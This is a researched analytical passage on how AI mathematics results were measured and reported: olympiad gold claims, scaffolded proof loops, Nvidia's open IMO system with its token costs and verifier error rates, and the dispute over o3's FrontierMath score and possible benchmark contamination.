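Tao compared contest formats in a thought experiment about students, and the formal systems provide two real examples. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points after three days but only 7 within the exam's time limit. Seed-Prover's score rose from 30 to 35 with more computation, which in 2025 was the difference between silver and gold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reply that they avoided these particular changes. Their 2025 systems worked in ordinary language and finished within 4.5 hours, and OpenAI's model had no tools. This is a strong argument against attributing the golds to the methods of 2024. The year-on-year improvement is also hard to dismiss, because DeepMind removed the translation step and the extra days and still scored seven points higher, though on a different exam.

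The time limit doesn't cap the total computation, and parallel work is also hard to reconcile with the rule that contestants work alone. In one of Tao's altered formats, all six students on a team work on the same problem and tell each other about their progress and dead ends. Gemini's parallel thinking resembles that format more than one student working alone, and OpenAI's multi-agent component may too.

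The general hints are a smaller concern, because students get years of coaching and would all know advice such as trying small cases first. The curated corpus is harder to judge, because DeepMind has not said whether Gemini saw it only in training or could also consult it during the exam. Training on it would be comparable to studying past papers, as every contestant does, but access during the exam would break the rule against bringing in books.

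Still, a good argument for allowing parallel work is that a company that can run many copies of a model during an exam can also run them on a real problem, and a mathematician who needs a proof won't mind how many copies it took. On this view, the golds are real achievements of the complete systems. They are weaker evidence of what the underlying model can do in a single run, because neither company reports what one run scored. Readers therefore can't tell how many more problems were solved because of parallel computation.

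Cost also matters, because a proof that takes a few dollars of computation can become part of ordinary mathematical work, while one that takes a large share of a company's chips for an afternoon is closer to a demonstration. The developers had practical reasons not to publish their costs, including competition with each other, but users can't tell from the announcements which kind of result they are looking at.

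Tao said he would not comment on self-reported competition results whose methodology the developers hadn't disclosed in advance. That standard would exclude most of what is known about the 2025 golds. It seems too strict for judging whether the proofs are correct, since anyone can read them. It is about right for ranking companies' systems, because a developer that fixes the number of runs, the amount of computation and the selection rule before seeing the problems can't adjust them afterwards to reach a medal. Outsiders can vary these settings themselves if the system is open, like Nvidia's for the 2026 olympiad.

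## What open replications of the olympiad results measured

Huang and Yang (2025), who had no access to either gold-winning system, developed the multi-step protocol with which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six 2025 problems. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* describes the procedure, and they published the code, so anyone who can pay for the model can rerun it, or change one part and see how the results differ. Nvidia went further in 2026 by entering the olympiad with a system whose model, training data and code anyone can download, and by counting the tokens used on each problem.

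### Huang and Yang's loop

Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens thinking about each request. On an olympiad problem it used almost the whole allowance on a first draft, and most of the drafts were poor. Huang and Yang's scaffold is a generate-verify-refine loop that spreads the work over many requests, each with its own allowance:

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all, and tells the model to hand in a partial result it can prove rather than a complete solution with hidden gaps.
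2. The model reviews its draft and improves it.
3. The same model, now with a verifier's prompt, checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. It sorts what it finds into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
4. The model reviews the bug report to weed out mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly anyway.
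6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times in a row, and rejects one in which critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

The five passes protect against chance oversights, but not against an error that the model never detects. Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed critical errors but sometimes flagged steps that mathematicians would accept. This was their impression from using it, and they didn't measure its error rate.

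In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang gave the model hints on two problems. Right after the statement of Problem 1, they added the sentence "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." For Problem 2, they suggested analytic geometry (working with coordinates). Both are standard methods that any contestant would know. Huang and Yang argued that the hints mainly reduced computation, because a system with many agents would assign one to each standard method anyway.

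The hints may have saved a lot of computation. With the hint for Problem 2, Gemini's first attempt was right apart from small calculation mistakes, and Huang and Yang called it the easiest problem on the exam for AI. MathArena gave Gemini the same problem without the hint, and it scored zero in four runs, although each run submitted the best of 32 attempts. In the third version of their paper, Huang and Yang deleted the two hints, changed nothing else in the code, and still got proofs of both problems. They say this took more computation but don't say how much more, which would have shown how much computation a one-line hint saves.

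The fourth version added two models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Without hints, the loop produced proofs of Problems 1 to 5 with each of the three models but failed on Problem 6, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to cover all but one square in each row and column of a large grid. Gemini's failed proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can lie to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right in another.

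### An unequal comparison

Huang and Yang compare these results with MathArena's scores for the same three models. GPT-5 earned 38.1% of the available points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok 4 21.4%. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes how these scores were obtained. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. MathArena repeated this four times, and two human judges graded each winning proof.

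MathArena's paper lists 5 points out of 42 for Grok 4, which is 11.9%, not 21.4%. Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7%, or 36 points, but five complete proofs are worth only 35. They seem to have counted a point for Problem 6.

The larger difficulty is that the two methods didn't get the same amount of computation. MathArena allowed 32 attempts plus the tournament, and one run through the exam cost about $108 with Gemini and $54 with GPT-5. Huang and Yang's loop runs until it accepts a proof or gives up, and they report no totals for runs, tokens or money. The first version of their paper does report 20 initial samples for Problem 3. If all 20 went through step 2, the model could have used up to 1.3 million thinking tokens before verification began, while MathArena's 32 attempts had a ceiling of about 1.05 million. The loop's higher score could therefore come from extra computation,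 better use of it, or both.

The scores also measure different things. MathArena reports an average, so a perfect proof in one run out of four adds only a quarter of its points. Huang and Yang report that the loop produced a proof of each of the five problems, but not how many complete runs ended without one. Their figure is therefore closer to pass@k than to an average score, although the loop had to identify its good proofs by itself.

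The baselines also don't show what the models can do alone, because a tournament chose among 32 attempts. One of MathArena's judges briefly looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament. If that is right, this selection tripled Gemini's score even without Huang and Yang's loop.

MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students that took place after they released the code. Gemini scored 94.5% in the code's loop and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 3rd and 92nd among 434 contestants. Because an independent group ran the loop on new problems, the improvement doesn't depend on choices Huang and Yang made during the test. The loop still used more computation than the model did on its own, so the comparison was not compute-matched.

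### The same model at 21 and 35 points

The loop also works with much smaller models. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. When it wrote one solution per problem, it scored 21 points on the 2025 olympiad, two above the bronze cutoff. In Huang and Yang's loop, it scored 35, the same as the two companies' systems.

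Problems 1 and 3 account for most of the difference, since each went from 1 point to 7. The loop also repaired nearly complete solutions to Problems 4 and 5, which had each scored 6 points. It did not raise the score on Problem 6. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 15 to 35, equal to the best result among 340 human contestants.

The comparison is flawed because a program graded the single solutions while human experts graded the ones from the loop. If the program was harsher, part of the 14-point gain came from the change of grader. An exam also has only six problems, so solving two more is enough to move from bronze to gold. On IMO-ProofBench, a broader collection of olympiad-style proof problems, the loop produced a smaller gain, raising the score from 57.6% to 70.2%.

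Unlike Huang and Yang, Li and colleagues published enough to estimate how many tokens the loop uses. A run stops when a proof passes five verifications in a row, fails ten in a row, or has gone through 30 cycles, and each problem gets up to ten runs. On the USA olympiad, the median first draft took 106,000 tokens, the median revision 83,000 and the median verification 28,700. At those lengths, a proof that needs one revision and then passes all five verifications uses roughly 330,000 tokens, three times as many as a single draft. A problem that uses up all ten runs at full length takes about 35 million, more than 300 times as many as a single draft. The 14 extra points took somewhere between these amounts per problem, but the average is unknown.

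### Nvidia's entry in the 2026 olympiad

Nvidia's system took part officially in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. IMO graders gave full marks to four of its six solutions. The other two, to Problems 3 and 6, earned a single point apiece. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) that the system worked in ordinary language from the organisers' problem statements, without Lean, other tools or internet access.

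The system combines three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One is the version that Nvidia had already released. Nvidia made the second by fine-tuning the released version on examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs. It made the third through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes proofs and earns rewards for good ones. For every problem, the system works like this:

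1. Each version writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or searching for counterexamples.
2. The fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions judge every proof eight times each, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it a 1.
3. If it accepts none, it takes up to 16 of the best proofs so far and attaches up to eight criticisms to each. All three versions then write four revisions of each proof, which makes up to 192 new proofs. These go back to step 2, and the search ends after at most eight rounds.
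4. Each version can supply one finalist. All three versions score every finalist 16 times on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average over its 48 scores.

The eight prompts applied what Huang and Yang had said about hints. Nobody at Nvidia had to guess which method would solve a particular problem, because the system could try them all. For a problem that went through all eight rounds, the system would generate up to 1,728 proofs and more than 27,000 judgments before the final selection.

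Moshkov and colleagues counted tokens and GPU-hours at two points, first when the proof that the system eventually submitted had been through verification, and again when work on the problem stopped.

| Problem | Points | Round of the submitted proof | Tokens until proof | Tokens in total | GPU-hours until proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 218 million | 12 | 459 |
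| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 318 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 641 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 231 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 253 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 650 million | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 million | 2.31 billion | 1,464 | 4,785 |

On Problem 1 the second token count, 218 million, is 39 times the first, 5.57 million. The system had hundreds of attempts under way when one of them succeeded, and it finished the round before it stopped. An attempt and its checks used about 570,000 tokens on average, so the system had the proof after roughly ten attempts' worth of work. A developer could truthfully report either count for this proof, so readers need to know which one a company means when it quotes a single number.

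The four complete proofs took 289 million tokens, an eighth of the total. Problems 3 and 6 used more than half of the tokens and earned two points between them. This is expected, since a search with a strict verifier uses most of its tokens on the problems it can't solve. The number of tokens used for a typical solved problem is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for a whole exam.

The run also shows how little the time limit restricts computation. The three searches on each day ran at the same time and shared Nvidia's chips. Their GPU-hours equal an average of about 560 GPUs running throughout the 4.5-hour session on the first day and 500 on the second. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes and the other two submissions within 100. Nvidia let the search for Problem 6 continue after the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it found a better solution. Independent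 mathematicians without the official marking scheme gave this solution 4 points out of 7. Finding it took 610 million tokens beyond those used during the exam, almost as many as all six exam submissions had taken together.

### More attempts or different ones

Because rerunning the full system is expensive, Moshkov and colleagues at Nvidia tested the system's parts on 30 problems. Twenty came from a set of 200 that Nvidia had created with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, and ten came from recent competitions. The team chose problems that varied in difficulty for the released version of the model, including ten that this version had failed to solve in a preliminary run. Three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) graded the results. If their scores differed by more than two points, all three graded again after reading each other's assessments. The lowest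 of the three scores counted.

One experiment tested how best to use tokens in the first round. The table lists the number of attempts each version made per problem. "RL" stands for the reinforcement-learning version.

| First-round attempts | Tokens for writing proofs | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury points out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 RL | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| 256 RL | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
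| 128 RL and 64 fine-tuned | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| 128 RL and 128 fine-tuned | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |
| 128 RL and 128 released | 1.06 billion | 13 | 140 |

Doubling the attempts of one version added one accepted problem and four jury points. Using nearly the same number of tokens on the fine-tuned version instead added two problems and 24 points. This comparison is compute-matched, at least for writing proofs. The points are stronger evidence than the accepted problems, because a difference of one problem out of 30 could easily be luck and the test used a looser acceptance rule than the olympiad did.

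The two versions did well together because they solved different problems. Of the 18 problems in the fourth row, the system accepted proofs from both versions on six, only from the reinforcement-learning version on seven, and only from the fine-tuned version on five. Doubling the reinforcement-learning version's attempts recovered just one of those five. Iyengar had found that two small models from different companies mostly got stuck on the same problems, but these two versions of one model did not. Differences in training can evidently add more variety than using models from different companies. A second version doesn't always help, though, and the released one added no problems with accepted proofs in the first round.

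Revision seems to have been a better use of computation than fresh attempts. When the reinforcement-learning version ran the whole search alone, the system accepted proofs for 7 problems after the first round, 12 after the second and 23 after the eighth. Each later round consisted of 128 revisions, so the first 128 revisions added five problems. In the other experiment, 128 further fresh attempts added one. The two experiments used different acceptance rules, so the comparison is rough.

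The complete system, with all three versions, scored 188 of 210 jury points on these problems, compared with 180 for the reinforcement-learning version alone. The gain was modest, and Moshkov and colleagues point out that the runs used different amounts of computation.

Several more elaborate methods did not help. Giving the model notes drawn from all earlier attempts at a problem sped up the early rounds but ended with 42 accepted problems instead of 44. Asking it to merge the useful parts of four different proofs solved 22 of 47 problems in one round, the same number as revising one proof at a time. Nvidia also tried to reduce verification by replacing the full set of judgments on first-round drafts with three quick ones and passing only the 32 best drafts on for revision. In 44% of the problems that the standard system had solved in a later round, this discarded the draft that had led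 to the successful proof. Much of the computation in such a system therefore goes into identifying which flawed drafts are worth keeping.

### How often the verifiers were wrong

Nvidia also measured the error rates, of which Huang and Yang had given only impressions. The team took 300 proofs from the complete system's run on the 30 problems: the 25 that the system had accepted and 275 others covering the range of verifier scores. The jury of outside models graded the proofs, and only those that received the full 7 points counted as correct. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

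| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released version, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% | 95, 56 |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 44, 22 |
| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 38, 8 |
| RL and fine-tuned, 16 of 16 (used at the olympiad) | 1.1% | 81.3% | 23, 2 |
| RL and fine-tuned, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 50, 30 |
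| RL and fine-tuned, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 85, 45 |

Allowing two dissenting judgments raises the false-accept rate from 1.1% to 17%. The relaxed rule accepts 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The sample is small and the 95% intervals are wide (0 to 2.7% for the strict rule, 6.5 to 27.9% for the relaxed one), but they don't overlap.

The strict rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. Nvidia could tolerate this because a correct proof that is rejected usually stays among the top candidates, gets revised in the next round, and can still become the submission if the system accepts nothing else. After accepting a wrong proof, however, the system soon stops looking for a right one. Rejecting correct proofs requires extra computation, which helps explain how a run can reach billions of tokens.

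The 300 proofs include unusually many hard cases, because Nvidia chose many that had scored well with the verifiers. The percentages are useful for comparing rules on the same proofs, but they don't show what share of wrong proofs would be accepted in an ordinary run. That share is probably lower, since most wrong proofs are easier to spot.

Of the two wrong proofs that the strict rule accepted, one had only a minor formal slip and got 6 points from the jury. The other got zero. It rearranged columns in a way the problem doesn't allow, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Yet all three versions of the model gave it full marks in all eight of their judgments. SU-01's failed solution to Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad also relied on an invalid rearrangement of columns. Moshkov and colleagues don't identify their problem, so it may be the same one. Language models in general may also be prone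 to this mistake, in which case more readings by similar models wouldn't catch it.

For DeepSeekMath-V2, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs, another to verify them, and a third, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the verifier's criticisms are sound. Huang and Yang prompt a model to do the same kind of check in step 4 of their loop. Both of the newer systems drew on this work. Nvidia largely followed DeepSeek's reward design in reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade SU-01's proofs during training. SU-01 could therefore learn to make errors that this grader regularly misses.

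The outside jury also consists of language models, so it may share the weaknesses of the verifiers it was meant to check. The olympiad allowed a comparison with human grading. Nvidia's own verifiers and the jury both put the system's score at about 32, two points above the official 30, with the whole difference on Problems 3 and 6. The system kept searching for proofs of both problems until the deadline, which suggests that its verifiers never unanimously accepted a proof of either and that the models gave too much partial credit. The two-point error is small on a 42-point exam, but it is larger than the one-point margin by which Nvidia cleared the gold cutoff.

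Human graders mostly agreed that the proofs the models unanimously accepted were correct. Official graders gave full marks to the four olympiad proofs whose acceptance ended the search. In the experiment on reducing verification, human experts graded 14 proofs that the standard system had accepted and found 13 fully correct. The other proof was for a problem whose statement lacked necessary assumptions.

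### What open systems show about closed ones

The open results make it quite believable that scaffolding and parallel work supplied a large part of the 2025 gold scores. A loop raised SU-01's score from 21 points to 35, and Nvidia's run fit 2.31 billion tokens into two exam sessions. Neither result shows that OpenAI or Google DeepMind did anything similar.

Nvidia's token count can't be used to estimate how many tokens the closed systems used, because the number of attempts a system needs depends heavily on how good its model is. With independent attempts and a perfect checker, a model that succeeds once in ten tries needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of a correct proof, while one that succeeds once in a hundred needs about 230. A stronger closed model could have won gold with a fraction of Nvidia's computation, but it could also have used more. The exams also differed, so the scores of 35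 points in 2025 and 30 in 2026 can't be used to rank the systems.

Huang and Yang came closest to a direct comparison because they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the same family as the Deep Think system that won gold. They didn't test Deep Think itself because Google offered no API for it, and its chat interface didn't let users turn off web search, which could have found published solutions. Even a test of the public Deep Think wouldn't have isolated the scaffold's contribution, because the version used at the olympiad had also received extra training and a curated set of solutions.

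The results of the open and closed systems match most clearly on Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad. Neither gold-winning system solved it, and Huang and Yang's loop failed on it with three different models and also with SU-01. The loop could repair a nearly complete proof or find a rare good draft among many bad ones, but on this problem the models apparently produced neither.

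## How o3's FrontierMath score fared under independent testing

Outsiders have never been able to rerun the systems that won gold in 2025, but they came closer with o3. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that the model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, and it released a model called o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which had created the test, then ran the released model itself and got a score of about 10%.

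### Hidden problems with short answers

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4, which was added later, is research-level mathematics. In the first version, Tiers 1 to 3 had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50. Epoch published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4 as examples, and tests models on the remaining 290 and 48.

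For each problem, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, usually a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program checks the answer against a key and gives no partial credit. Random guesses almost never succeed, because the answers tend to be large numbers or complicated expressions.

A model can still reach a correct answer while skipping much of the intended reasoning. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, produced on FrontierMath. Thirteen traces ended in a correct answer, and in a substantial minority of those the model had partly guessed. In one case it used a correct conjecture to get the answer without trying to prove it. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved a Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that cut out much of the work.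 The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed.

### Two scores for each model

When OpenAI announced o3, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The company's chart compared o3's 25.2% with a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* shows.

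The announcement also contained a much lower score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed it out in a comment on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. He wrote that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch didn't know what the higher scores meant, but Glazer thought they could reflect some combination of extreme amounts of computation, tools, scaffolding and a majority vote among attempts.

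Chen's remark confirms that computation contributed to o3's result. OpenAI didn't disclose how many tokens the model used per problem, how many attempts it made, whether it could run code, or how it chose its final answer. Epoch believes the test used 180 problems. If so, the 25.2% score can't come from a single attempt at each problem, because 45 correct answers would give 25.0% and 46 would give 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or scored a different number of problems.

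OpenAI gave more detail about o3-mini. It reported that the model, at the high reasoning setting and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt, including more than 28% of those in Tier 3. It also reported 20% for eight tries, apparently without the tool. In Epoch's own test at the same reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 11%.

| Model | Tester | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
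| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | "Aggressive" test-time compute, details undisclosed | 25.2% |
| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | Lower setting, details undisclosed | 10% or less |
| o3, April 2025 | Epoch AI | Epoch's scaffold, with Python | About 10% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python tool, first attempt | Over 32% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Eight tries | 20% |
| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | Epoch's scaffold, with Python | 11% |

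The higher scores misled even people who knew the benchmark well. After the December announcement, Glazer expected o3 to win olympiad gold easily. The essay's author then tried o3-mini in the ordinary chat interface on problems from a Hungarian school competition, and judged it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. He attributed most of the mismatch to the kind of problem, since questions with a short numerical answer often need less creativity than proofs. Glazer replied that the public could not get the 32% level of performance from the model.

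### A different o3

Epoch's 10% doesn't show that OpenAI's 25.2% was false, because the two organisations tested different things. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the lower score from December matches Epoch's result. It also reports a statement from the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on visual puzzles before its release. The foundation said the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested, and that every version on sale used less computation.

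OpenAI agreed that the model had changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had optimised the released o3 to be cheaper and more generally useful. People who started using o3 in April therefore got neither the model nor the computation behind the 25% score reported in December.

### Which explanations survive

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page that also covers the lower tiers, gives three possible reasons for the gap between Epoch's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute, or the gap may be due to the different problem sets, since OpenAI used 180 problems from the November 2024 version of the benchmark and Epoch used 290 from the February 2025 version.

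The choice of problems can explain only part of the difference in scores. Suppose the older 180 problems all stayed in the collection, and the released o3 solved none of the newer ones. Its 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers, which would be 16% of 180. If the older set also included the ten problems that Epoch later published, and o3 solved all ten, its score would still be under 22%. The same extreme assumptions would raise o3-mini from 11% to about 23%, well short of 32%. These upper limits ignore revisions to individual problems and the few points by which scores vary between runs, but the problem set probably had a much smaller effect than the maximum. OpenAI's two scores for o3 also differ by at least 15 points, presumably on the same problems.

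Access to Python can't be the whole explanation either, because Epoch's scaffold also lets the model run code. That tool is basic, though, since each calculation has to finish within 30 seconds and nothing carries over from one call to the next.

Repeated attempts could produce a gap of this size. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the Tier 1–3 problems in one run. It solved 35% at least once in two runs, 39% in four, 43% in eight and 46% in 32. The gains kept shrinking, and 100 further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems yielded no solutions. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 27% in one run and 49% at least once in 16, including 14 problems that no other model had solved.

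These are pass@k scores, and a majority vote among the same attempts would usually do worse. But eight attempts raised GPT-5's score by up to 14 points, and OpenAI's figures suggest that they at least doubled o3-mini's. Many attempts and a good way to choose between them might have raised o3's score from 10% to about 25%.

For o3-mini, OpenAI described the 32% as a first-attempt score. That rules out pass@k, but the scaffold could still have chosen each answer by a vote among several. Glazer read traces from the high-scoring run and called them extremely long. The model went back over its reasoning, caught many of its own mistakes and backtracked until it was confident of an answer. Epoch's scaffold limited models to 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when Epoch raised the limit tenfold. GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% with the higher limit, but it had exceeded the old one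 on only 3% of problems, so some of the gain was probably chance. A model that relied on much longer reasoning could have lost more points under the old limit.

The best explanation for the o3-mini gap is therefore a mix of longer reasoning and a better scaffold. Public data don't show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues didn't have the code or tools OpenAI used, or all of the traces. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the scaffold and letting others run it with different token limits. For o3, outsiders would also need the December model.

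### What OpenAI could see

Access to the problems is a separate concern, because a company that has the answers can raise its score without extra computation. Epoch's contract barred it from mentioning OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement on 20 December. It then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement.

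In January 2025, after contributors and researchers complained, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions of all but a hold-out set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors didn't have the same access.

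Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a promise, and this one may not rule out using the problems to choose between models. A developer can test several versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever scores highest. Even if no version trained on the answers, the final score would be too high, because the developer picked the model partly for doing well on these problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

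Some critics, including the economist Paul Romer, weren't reassured. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer argued that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3, and complained that Epoch's messages about the hold-out set were muddled. Besiroglu had indeed written as if the set already existed, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

The Decoder quotes Glazer as believing that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, though he added that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the hold-out set. The timing somewhat supports his view, because the mathematicians had only begun writing the problems a few months before the announcement, which left OpenAI little time to use them.

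OpenAI's low December score is also evidence against the simplest kind of cheating, which is memorising the answers. A model that had memorised them shouldn't need "aggressive" computation to repeat them, yet o3 scored 10% or less at the lower setting. The traces from o3-mini also suggest that it wasn't reciting answers, because they contain long searches and many errors rather than sudden correct answers. Neither observation rules out the subtler possibility that OpenAI chose between versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores.

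### Results on the hold-out problems

Epoch AI has since published hold-out comparisons for later OpenAI models. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld both for the other 20.

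| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI's models had benefited from the solutions, they should have done worse on the held-out problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them in Tiers 1 to 3 but much better in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of them came from the held-out 20.

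These comparisons can detect only a large advantage. With 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the difference would have to be about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The comparisons are still reasonably good evidence that most of the later models' scores didn't come from the answer key. They don't directly test the December 2024 version of o3, and neither company appears to have published a hold-out result for it. Epoch AI has also created a separate benchmark from open Erdős problems, which have no solutions for a developer to obtain in advance.

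### Errors in the answer key

When Epoch launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, after an AI-assisted review, it announced that about a third seemed to have fatal errors. It released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295, of which 285 are private. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private.

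Errors usually lower a model's score, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed broadly similar. The 25.2% may therefore understate how many problems o3 could have solved with correct statements and a correct key. But errors also affect Epoch's 10%, so they don't explain the gap unless they were much more common among the problems Epoch had added.

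In October 2025, Epoch found that 57% of the Tier 1–3 problems had been solved at least once by some model, and guessed that repeated runs would never get past 70%. It assumed at the time that at most 10% of the problems were faulty. Faulty problems probably explain part of what looked like a limit on the models.

The errors in the answer keys could have been used to check for contamination. A model that often gave a key's wrong answers, without making the mistakes that led to them, would very likely have seen the key. Outsiders can't run this check on the December o3 because they don't have its answers.

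### Astra and Tier 4

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model, Astra, scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. It described the tier as saturated, meaning that it is now too easy to show differences between the best models. Leaked answers can hardly explain the score. Epoch had withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI and removed seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the withheld problems should remain. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to them, Astra missed at most one problem that the company had never had.

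The comparison with other models is less reliable. OpenAI notes beneath the table that scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the result from whichever reasoning setting did best. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI also changed other models' figures after publication. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 83% to 80.5% and then returned to 83%. Astra's score stayed the same. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so Claude's initial drop amounts to four problems. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that the company made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

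Astra's result shows that a model can now solve nearly all of these problems, which are meant to be harder than the ones o3 faced. The dispute over o3 therefore matters little for judging what AI can do in late 2026. GPT-5 had already reached the 25% level in 2025, in a single run on Epoch's ordinary scaffold with the old token limit. But later models' results can't confirm o3's score. OpenAI could still test the December o3 on the held-out problems at both of its original settings and publish the number of attempts and tokens used.

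## How AlphaEvolve searches and what the search costs

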